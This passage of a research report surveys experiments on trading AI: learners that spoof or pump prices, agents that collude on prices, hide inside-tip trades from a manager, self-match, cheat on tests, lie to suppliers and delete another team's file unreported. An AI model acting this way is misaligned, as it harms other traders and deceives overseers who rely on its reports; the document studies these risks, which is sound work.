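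This evidence is weaker than the 50% suggests. Profits varied by well over $1,000 from trial to trial for most symbols, and each average covers 180 trials. If those trials were independent, the $270 gain would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. Both conditions used the same stocks on the same days, so a matched comparison might give a firmer answer. The median profit also rose for eight of the nine symbols, which makes a real effect more likely.

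The source of the learner's gain is less clear. The mood-following trader's average loss grew from about $17 to about $20, which accounts for roughly 1% of it. Most of the rest presumably came from the replayed orders, which the original traders could no longer change. Byrd infers the manipulation from the increase in profit and does not report how often a post's tone suited the learner's position.

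Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading that the learner had already practised on in five passes. Without posts or the mood-following trader, the learner made more than $500 on that hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. A trader that has largely memorised an hour of prices can choose its posts with a knowledge of upcoming prices that no real trader has. The victim followed a fixed script, so it could not learn to distrust the feed. Byrd proposes replacing it with a second learner, which might start to ignore the posts once they became misleading enough.

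### Learning to pump by trading

A trader can also push up a price with its own purchases. Mizuta's *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), which Tsaknaki and colleagues summarise, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, combines and varies the best-performing strategies. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy in an artificial market that included trend followers, who buy because the price is rising and so raise it further.

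Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a learner in a market without trend followers. It was the market from the previous section's round-trip example, where many small purchases raise the price by more than a few large sales lower it. The learner's only inputs were its holdings, the current price and the number of steps that had passed. It could buy or sell up to 15 lots at each of twenty steps, and a final step closed any open position. After 500 practice round trips, it had learned to buy throughout and sell everything at the end.

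The researchers then tested this strategy on 1,000 new round trips at each of three volatility levels. They compared it with a more traditional approach that starts with the correct form of the price-impact formula, estimates its parameters from a sample of simulated orders, and uses them to calculate the best round trip.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 practice trips | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders |
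|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 (based on Microsoft) | 0.0011, indistinguishable from zero | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

With volatility based on Microsoft shares, no approach worked. At less than a fifth of that volatility, the learner made a small but statistically detectable profit and beat the traditional approach, even when the traditional approach had ten times as much data. At the lowest volatility, the traditional approach did better than the learner if it had 5,000 orders to learn from, but still lost money with 500. A trader with the right theory but poor estimates can confidently calculate a plan that loses money. The learner avoids this problem because it never estimates the parameters.

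Part of the learned strategy came from the set-up. The reward in the main experiment adds the value of each purchase, whereas a profit calculation would subtract it, so buying counts as income at every step. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this is why the learner bought first. When they reversed the sign, it sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in their model. Both versions required the closing trade.

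The learner still had to find the right trade size, and most sizes lose money. With these parameters, a trader who buys the same quantity at all twenty steps and then sells everything makes a profit only if each purchase is below about 0.14 lots, less than a hundredth of the permitted maximum. The best such strategy buys about 0.07 lots at a time and earns roughly 0.0005, which is also what the learner averaged at the two lower volatilities. The learner had apparently come close to the best strategy of this kind, but one that sold over several steps could have earned more than twice as much.

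A profit this small would be very hard to learn from live trading. At the Microsoft-based volatility, the learner's results varied so widely that it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish an average gain of 0.0005 from chance. Tsaknaki and colleagues derive that volatility from an order that takes 0.39 of a trading day. If each round trip took that long, 30,000 in a row would take more than 45 years.

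### Several learners in one market

A lone learner has to find traders it can exploit. When several learners share a market, each one's behavior also affects what the others learn. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a case in which every learner knows an asset's true value and can profit by trading before the price reflects it.

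In each round, the learners choose how much to trade. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a large group of long-term investors respond to the price but ignore news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order flow. If the asset is worth more than its price, a learner gains by buying heavily, but heavy buying pushes the price toward the true value and reduces every learner's profit. A cartel would therefore agree to buy less, but the learners can't make agreements. Each one uses basic Q-learning, with a table whose states record only the last price, the last true value and the current true value.

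Across a wide range of settings, the learning traders traded less aggressively and earned more than traders who were competing would. Dou and colleagues attribute this to two different processes.

When there is little noise and the long-term investors are numerous, the price reveals how aggressively everyone traded. Early in training, aggressive trading appears most profitable because the other learners are still acting at random. As random actions become rarer, the learners all trade aggressively against one another and their profits from it fall. Through occasional experiments, a learner then finds that caution is more profitable after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Once all the learners trade cautiously after such rounds, the price keeps moving moderately, so they stay cautious. If the price does jump, they return to aggressive trading for a time. This works as a punishment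 for whoever traded too aggressively, although no learner represents the other learners or the idea of punishing them. Economists had long known that rational traders could sustain a cartel in this way.

When noise is high, the price is too erratic for any of this, and the learners trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose aggressive trading is worth 10 a round on average and cautious trading 6. A run of bad luck can pull the learner's estimate for aggressive trading down to 4. The learner then stops trading aggressively, so it never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. Good luck that raises the estimate to 16 does no lasting harm, because the learner keeps trading aggressively and the estimate drifts back to 10. Over time, mistakes in the cautious direction accumulate. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial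 intelligence" of the low-noise case. Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that profits exceed the competitive level when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling the learners' behaviour "collusion". The word ordinarily means a secret agreement, and the researchers say the behaviour involves no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest in the high-noise case, where the learners hold back because of their own past losses and not in response to one another. In the low-noise case, each learner's behaviour depends on what the others just did, as it would in a cartel. In both cases, prices reflect less information and other people find it harder to trade. But neither case fits any of the three tactics this report covers, because a trader that holds back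 creates no false impression of supply or demand.

The follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes behavior much closer to a pump-and-dump. Its learners have an added planning component that lets them anticipate how a trade now will change the situations they face later. They trade alongside trend followers, as in Mizuta's experiment, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing with limited means.

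When trend following is strong, the learners buy together on good news and push the price well above what the news justifies. The trend followers join in, and the learners then sell to them as the price comes back down. The reverse can also happen, with the price falling too far. Goldstein reports that the basic learners from the earlier study do not do this.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far too high, each learner would do best to sell before the others. If one defects early, no large bubble forms, so the others can do little to punish it. The learners solve both problems with a more elaborate version of the low-noise cartel, in which what they do next depends on how far the price has moved.

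The result doesn't directly cover the agents that brokers now offer, because the traders in this experiment learned by practising in a single simulated market until their behaviour settled. They do have a planning module, and Dou describes planning as the core technology behind "agentic" AI systems.

### Conditions that the successful experiments share

In every experiment where a learner manipulated others, something in the market responded to the learner predictably and kept doing so at a loss. In Byrd's two markets, it was the order-book followers and the trader who believed the posts. For Mizuta and Dou, it was trend followers. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' model, it was the price formula, which never adjusts however often the learner exploits it. Real traders who lose money notice and change their programs, so a tactic that works for ten simulated days might last an hour on a busy stock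 exchange. But markets don't always adapt so quickly. From February until August 2026, Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract kept a settlement rule that rewarded last-second trading.

The designers had also supplied every action the tactic needed and a reward that did not depend on how the learner made its money. Byrd's first experiment shows how much the available actions matter, because the learner that could not post or cancel bids did not spoof in the same market. None of these experiments produced wash trading, and none rewarded trading volume.

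All the learners could also practise in a simulator, where they could place thousands of random orders without losing real money. To learn manipulation, though not the high-noise kind of collusion, they also needed the extra profit to be large compared with ordinary price movements. Byrd's spoofing learner met this condition, with profits more than a hundred times those of honest trading. The round trip met it only when volatility was far below Microsoft's.

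Goldstein argues that the difference between simulation and reality matters less for algorithms than for people, who may act differently because they know they are in a laboratory. But the same algorithm could still learn something different in a real market, because what it learns depends on the traders around it, and the researchers chose the ones in the simulation. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) did more than most studies to make its market realistic, by calibrating how predictable returns were. Its learners showed the same general pattern of behaviour as perfectly informed rational traders, but in some conditions the pattern was much weaker. If the same holds for manipulation, the experiments are a better guide to which tactics a learner might find than to how much it would earn from them.

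Learning programs already operate in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that hedge funds increasingly use AI for trading. Firms have good reason to train such programs in simulators first, since random experiments with real money are expensive. But a program that learned to spoof in a simulator, against traders easily misled by the order book, could keep placing deceptive orders on a real exchange, even if they no longer made money, until further training removed the behaviour.

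## What language-model agents do in simulated markets

The learning traders in the previous section learned to manipulate the market by placing thousands of orders and repeating whatever raised their reward. A language-model agent doesn't normally learn this way, because its training ends before a customer connects it to an account. After that, a profitable trade affects later ones only through the notes the agent carries from pass to pass. An agent that acts once a minute also gets only 390 passes in a US trading day, too few for much trial and error.

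Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that a learning trader has no information about regulation. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text about manipulation and the laws against it.

Profit may not be a language-model agent's main aim. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market and gave each agent a strategy in words, such as value investing or market making. The agents kept to their strategies even when they lost money. Lopez-Lira concluded that language models try to follow instructions accurately and do not inherently maximise profit. One agent's prompt described it as a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. The agent calculated from the dividend and the interest rate that a share was worth $28, saw a market price of $29, and offered 1,000 shares at $29.50, an ordinary order. An agent that follows instructions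 this closely may pass up a profitable manipulation that nobody asked for, but it may also take an aggressive instruction more literally than its user intended.

### Market makers that traded with themselves

Nandi and colleagues tested whether language models would trigger surveillance rules while doing legitimate jobs. In each of 1,680 simulated sessions, either Claude Haiku 5.5 or the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded one invented stock for twelve minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders or cancellations. In half the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker and had to keep its position within 30 lots of zero.

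Half of the prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Some sessions had order gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, and in some sessions the price responded to displayed orders. Surveillance rules were then used to check each session for four patterns. Three resemble spoofing or layering. In these, the agent trades on one side of the market while displaying orders on the other, then cancels the displayed orders within three minutes of placing them, when almost none of their volume has been filled. The fourth is a self-match, in which the agent trades with itself.

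Neither model triggered an alert while buying. Haiku bought about 60% of its 40 lots, and Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40. Both models triggered alerts as market makers, and every alert was a self-match. The table covers the market-making sessions without an order gate.

| Model and prompt | Sessions | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
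| Haiku, with reminder | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |

A market maker can easily trade with itself by accident. Suppose the agent is offering to buy 10 lots at $10.00 and sell 10 lots at $10.02. A minute later, it judges that the price is rising and raises both quotes by two cents, to $10.02 and $10.04. If it sends the new buy order before cancelling the old sell order, the two match and the agent buys 10 lots from itself. Sonnet traded more than Haiku, which gave it more chances to make this mistake and may explain part of the difference.

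Although this fill looks like a wash trade in the exchange's records, it would be one only if the agent had arranged it to make the market look busier, and nothing in these sessions rewarded trading volume.

Self-matches may be more common in real markets, where Nandi and colleagues found one-minute price changes two to four times as volatile as in their simulator. They also tested scripted trading schedules that had never matched with themselves on simulated prices. On real prices, these schedules triggered self-match alerts in 17 of 30 windows for Microsoft and 23 of 30 for Intel, because larger price moves caused their new orders to match their own waiting orders.

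In a comparison of matched sessions, the reminder reduced Sonnet's alert rate by an estimated 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 20. This is smaller than the drop in the table, probably because the comparison includes gated sessions, in which self-matches were impossible. Haiku had almost no self-matches to prevent, and the reminder made it trade 2.8 fewer lots per session. The reminder also made Haiku more likely to give replies that the software couldn't read, which spoiled 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder and 4 of 360 without it.

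The absence of spoofing is encouraging but limited evidence. About 600 of the 1,680 sessions had no order gate. Even if those sessions were fully independent, seeing no spoofing in them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 200. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent customers ran one such session a day, that rate would produce 750 cases a day.

The market-making task also discouraged large displayed orders. The simulator kept 10 lots at each price, and the rule for a single deceptive order required at least three times the usual quantity, or about 30 lots. An agent that respected its 30-lot position limit would rarely display that much. The layering rule had no size requirement, and Sonnet tended to spread its orders over several prices. In gated sessions, the gate stopped it 63 times from placing orders at a third price on the same side. In ungated sessions, this never triggered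 a layering alert, presumably because Sonnet did not cancel the orders soon after trading on the other side.

The study barely tested planned manipulation. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so the agents could not work through a plan before replying, and neither task put much pressure on them to make money. Both models came from one company, and each session gave them only twelve decisions. The whole study cost $18.60, so a much larger test would be affordable.

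Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet directly for a manipulative strategy. The prompt described the simulator, the surveillance rules and how prices responded to displayed orders, and asked for a trading schedule that would profit from that response without raising an alert. Sonnet declined in all 240 rounds, explained that this was a request for spoofing designed to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. Because the researchers never reworded the prompt, the refusals show only that Sonnet recognises spoofing when a request describes it this plainly, not what it would do if spoofing were just one way to reach an innocent-sounding goal.

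### Knowing a rule and obeying it

During ordinary trading, an agent has to notice for itself that a rule applies to the order it is about to send. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rules that are easier to check than a ban on manipulation. Each agent started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The prompt listed the rules of one of five market settings. In the Chinese setting, for example, agents could not trade at a price more than 10% from the previous close, sell shares on the day they bought them, or sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall. The price jumped by about 15% on the fourth day and fell by about 15% on the seventh, which made the price limit matter. Software rejected any order that broke a rule.

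One agent, running on the older model DeepSeek V4 Pro, noted that the stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

Newer models also made such mistakes regularly. On average, 8.0% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra broke a rule, compared with 11.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.8% for Kimi K3. Some of these breaches were hard to avoid, because the prompt left out details such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. But when Luo and colleagues supplied the missing details, the rejection rate barely changed for Astra (7.7% to 7.8%) or Fable (12.0% to 12.3%).

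The researchers also varied the agent's goal. One version of the prompt asked for good risk-adjusted returns within the rules. Another told the agent that its only goal was maximum profit and that it should "push every boundary". A third asked for profit without detection. The table gives the share of orders that broke a rule under each goal. The study counts sessions without orders as zero, and the approximate figures in brackets exclude them.

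| Model | Returns within the rules | Maximum profit | Profit without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (14%) | 11.7% (16%) | 5.5% (11%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.2% (11%) | 13.6% (14%) | 13.6% (14%) |
| Kimi K3 | 13.6% (18%) | 12.3% (12%) | 9.5% (13%) |

The demand for maximum profit nearly doubled the breaches by Astra and Fable, mostly because it led them to trade in sessions when they otherwise would not have. Without those sessions, the increase is small for both models, and Kimi broke fewer rules under pressure.

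Telling the agent to be aggressive had a similar effect. The aggressive version of Astra broke a rule with 12.8% of its orders and the conservative version with 3.2%, but the conservative version placed no orders in 85% of its sessions. In the sessions where it did trade, about one order in five broke a rule. Luo and colleagues caution that the different prompts used different price paths, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wording.

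This study shows that an agent can state a rule correctly and break it in the same reply, apparently without meaning to. It can't show whether an agent would manipulate a market, because none of the rules concerned manipulation and the agents' orders did not move the price.

Other studies test whether models recognise manipulation by others. Nandi and colleagues cite one, by Pandey and Rajwal (2025), on how language models judge cases of market abuse. In such a test, the model judges conduct described to it, which is closer to Sonnet's refusals than to trading.

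Luo and colleagues made recognition harder by showing models up to nine trading records and asking whether a marked one was part of a manipulation. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Four models scored between 75% and 84% on spoofing. On pump-and-dump, Kimi scored 71% and the other three scored between 37% and 46%. These scores are for records with neutral account names. When the names hinted at each account's role, overall scores were 8 to 18 percentage points higher.

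An agent's own trades carry no such hints. An agent whose purchases are pushing up the price of a thinly traded token might therefore not recognise that it is partway into something that looks like a pump-and-dump, even if it could define the term.

### A pump-and-dump in separate steps

Manipulation can also consist of steps that each look acceptable on their own. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) put ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 into a simulated crypto exchange where they could trade, send messages and create tokens. The researchers ran the market eight times, for 72 cycles each, and every agent acted once per cycle. In four of the runs, another language model reviewed each financial request and could allow, flag or block it. It did not control messages.

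In one run, an agent called GoldenWhale created a token named MOON, kept 35 million units, and privately asked an agent called CryptoGuru to promote it. CryptoGuru bought some, publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, and privately planned to sell within a few cycles. A third agent, HappyTrader, bought 1.8 million tokens, citing CryptoGuru's recommendation. The reviewing model flagged the launch and CryptoGuru's purchase but blocked neither, and it allowed HappyTrader's purchase.

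In the third cycle, the two promoters announced that they had sold tokens, but the reviewing model had blocked both sales. HappyTrader cited the announcements and sold half of its holding. Much later, the reviewing model blocked four more attempts by GoldenWhale to sell, then only flagged a fifth. By the end of that cycle, GoldenWhale had no tokens left and about $17,000 more in cash.

The sequence contains the main elements of a pump-and-dump, but this can be seen only by looking at several requests together. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the cycle when it bought and rose by slightly more in the next, when it sold half. Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money.

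In the four reviewed runs, the reviewing model flagged 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious and blocked 503. It labelled 745 as possible wash trades and 41 as possible spoofing. These labels come from one language model's review of other models' requests, and nobody confirmed them case by case.

The scheme came from the researchers, who had told GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and had even suggested the name MOON. The agents chose the wording, timing and size of each step. The experiment shows that Haiku 4.5 was able and willing to carry out a pump-and-dump on a simulated exchange when its role required one. Sonnet 5.5's refusal to design a spoofing schedule doesn't contradict this, because both the model and the framing were different.

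### Trading on an inside tip

The best-known test of whether a language model will break a market rule for profit involves insider trading rather than manipulation. In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, had GPT-4 play an investment manager called Alpha at an invented firm. Alpha was under pressure to perform when a colleague sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it to its manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie. GPT-4 was much less likely to make the trade when the instructions strongly discouraged it.

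Five researchers at the Bank of Italy, who wrote *Chat Bankman-Fried*, at first failed to reproduce the result but later got models to make the trade. They reported that OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to have stronger guardrails than the other models they tried.

Later studies have repeated the scenario with other models. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded on the tip, wrote in its private reasoning that it should avoid mentioning the tip, and told the manager it had relied on public market data. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* tested a similar scenario on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 300 trials for each rewording of the prompt. If that title is accurate, no single percentage can describe how often a model trades on inside tips.

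Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario to find out what drives the concealment. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, started after Alpha had made the trade. The manager asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured a false answer. Concealment was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 points stronger for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip, so the models were responding to whether a lie could work. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones.

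Another of his comparisons bears on planned manipulation. In one version, he gave Alpha a motive for concealment by stating in the prompt that a report naming the source would trigger a reversal of the trade and cost the firm its gains. In another, he also gave it a tactic, which was to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Concealment was 48 points higher with the tactic than with the motive alone for Gemma, and 24 points higher for Qwen. A customer who asks an agent to grow a portfolio gives it a motive but no tactic. Both models are fairly small, however, and a stronger one might need less help.

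*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that the model may be playing a part. The prompt casts it as a trading bot in a dramatic story, and it may reasonably conclude that the user wants the story to continue and that nobody is really being deceived. This makes the scenario a weaker guide to what an agent would do in an ordinary brokerage account. But an order placed in a real market has the same effect on prices whether or not the model is playing a part.

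### Sellers that could message one another

Several experiments have found agents breaking the rules of competition without being told to. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each was told to maximise its total profit and given a chat channel that it could use or ignore, with no suggestion of what to use it for. Agents running on all 13 models tested used it to propose minimum prices or taking turns to win trades. One seller running on Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". When the researchers stopped sellers from messaging one another, some made deals with buyers instead.

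OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and scored each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These percentages are less reliable than the messages because they depend on the judgement of a single model, which was also a contestant. The prompt may also have encouraged the agents by describing each one as purely an execution algorithm and assigning risk checks to another system.

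*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured prices in a market where five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers treated $90 as the competitive price. All the sellers in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
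| Sellers cannot message one another | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can message one another | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Messaging led the sellers to coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but they sold fewer lots, and the profit figures are too uncertain to show whether messaging raised their profits. The pressure for profit came from a message in which the chief executive threatened to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The warning was that the exchange was monitoring sellers' messages and would revoke their licences if they colluded. The warning alone lowered the average price by about $4, but it made almost no difference when combined with the chief executive's threat.

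This result is a reason for caution about the conduct reminder in Nandi and colleagues' study, which reduced Sonnet's self-matches in a task with little pressure to make money. A customer who demands high returns might weaken the reminder's effect, and nobody has yet tested the reminder alongside such a demand in a securities market.

High prices alone would not prove that the sellers colluded. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which human traders who know only their own costs or valuations soon settle near the competitive price. That price was $2.00, and the humans averaged $2.03 in the fifth and final round. GPT-5.4 agents averaged $1.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents averaged $2.24, with much more variation from trade to trade. Language-model traders can miss the competitive price because they bargain badly, so the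 messages are better evidence of collusion than the prices.

Price-fixing is the clearest case in these experiments of agents choosing a forbidden method that nobody had suggested, though it is a different offence from spoofing, wash trading or a pump-and-dump. A customer's agent with a social media account could use it to contact other traders as well as to spread rumours.

### Accident, planning and learning from profit

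Experiments with language-model agents clearly support only one of the three routes to manipulation, the accidental one. Sonnet repeatedly bought from itself while trying to do a legitimate job. Many similar agents could also cause an accident by trading the same way at once, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that a single false post could set this off. Their orders would all be genuine, but the jump in volume and price could look like manipulation. The study did not simulate how the agents' trades would move the price, so the size of this effect is unknown.

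None of these experiments found an agent planning to spoof, wash trade or run a pump-and-dump on its own initiative. The price-fixing and insider-trading results show that a model's knowledge of the law does not always prevent misconduct. But the opportunity in those experiments was obvious, because the agent had just received a tip or could message its competitors. An agent would have to work out for itself that other traders react to its displayed orders, and then decide to exploit those reactions, to come up with spoofing. The one study that looked for spoofing during ordinary tasks switched off the agents' reasoning, which they would probably need to form such a plan.

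None of the experiments trained a language model on its trading results in a market that rewards manipulation, or let an agent build up notes over weeks of trading. The auctions offer weak evidence that notes or memory could matter. In one game, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 repeated a price arrangement with the same buyer six times and remarked that it had been profitable for both. If a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning with profit as the reward, the experiments on learning traders become much more relevant to the resulting agent.

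## What reward hacking in other tasks suggests about trading

None of the securities-market experiments described so far put a language-model agent under pressure to make money, with time to reason, in a market it could profitably manipulate. Researchers have created similar conditions in other settings, mostly programming tests and simulated businesses, and models there often cheat without being told to. How far these results apply to trading depends on how closely an account balance resembles the scores in those tests.

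### A passed test and a rising balance

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that recognises leap years. The developer will accept any function that passes three tests: it must return yes for 2024 and no for 2023 and 1900. An honest solution applies the calendar's rule. The agent could instead write a function that returns yes only for 2024, which passes all three tests but gets 2028 wrong.

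This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designer did not want. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have increasingly run into this problem as they train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a set of programming tasks that agents can cheat on by writing the expected answers into the code, as in the leap-year example, or by editing the test files.

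A trading agent is required to trade lawfully, but its score measures only the account's profit, so a dollar from spoofing raises the score as much as a dollar from a well-timed purchase.

A customer whose trading agent spoofs has much less reason to look for cheating than a developer whose coding agent cheats. The developer gets a function that doesn't work and will probably find out, while the customer makes money and strangers bear the loss.

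Whether an agent manipulates the market can also depend on how it believes it is scored. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. Such an agent might spoof if it believed it was graded only on its account balance, but trade cleanly if it believed a compliance officer would read its orders.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the most recent comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

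| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three kinds of conduct as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

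A brokerage agent can't tamper with its score, because the broker keeps the balance. Of the three kinds of cheating, manipulation is closest to crossing a boundary. The deleted file resembles manipulation because the agent's success harmed someone outside the task. Gray Swan's totals combine all three kinds, so they are not estimates of how often a model would cross a boundary, let alone spoof.

The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Robinhood demonstrated its in-app agents with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that made the seven lowest-scoring models. But the version matters, since Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

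Rates also vary with the task. In tests of hacking skill, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted as cheating any action that left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models cheated without being prompted to. When asked afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

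Other agents' behaviour can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work on display, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen an empty record.

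Trading agents could come across examples of cheating in their own notes or in strategies that other users share. A record of a large bid that helped sell some shares at a better price and was then cancelled might influence an agent much like a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A broker's software could block a manipulative order, but if the attempt stays in the agent's notes, the agent might try a variation.

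### What training on a flawed score can teach

The rates above are for finished models, but models can also learn reward hacking during training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training environments with deliberate flaws. In one, models submitted code in a structured file and learned tricks such as changing the score recorded there instead of solving the task. Models learned to exploit the flaws in all four through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat.

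Learning to cheat on one task can make a model behave worse elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misconduct on separate evaluations rose clearly when a model began to reward hack during training, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. According to Faisal, Anthropic similarly found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

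A simple change called "inoculation prompting" can weaken this effect. During training, the developer instructs the model to do the thing that would otherwise become a bad habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on Qwen-2-7B, a small model, using only coding answers written just to pass the test. With two of the four instructions, the trained model did better than it had before training, probably because it learned to cheat when asked to while still picking up useful skills such as correct syntax. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that had learned to hack under such prompts scored about as well on the wider evaluations as models that had never hacked.

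The same study tried to get this protection by training a model on invented documents which taught that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but this did not protect it from the wider misconduct. This is a reason to doubt that a model's stated views on market manipulation would predict its conduct after training on profit.

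The findings become directly relevant if a developer fine-tunes a trading agent's underlying model, using profit as the reward. In a simulator like Byrd's, the model could learn to spoof, as his learning trader did. The coding studies suggest that the same training could also make the agent less honest in general, for instance when it reports its trades to the customer.

Developers are trying to remove such flaws from their own training. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic credits updated training environments with a recent improvement. It also warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the misconduct could be.

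### Models told to maximise a bank balance

Coding tests have no customers, competitors or prices, so Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a closer comparison to trading. In it, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and answering complaints. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The prompt makes profit the primary goal and adds that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". This is a stronger instruction than "grow this portfolio", because it implies that nothing else counts.

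Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. Each balance below is the average of six runs in which the model had no competitors. The conduct described also comes from "arena" games, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
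| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

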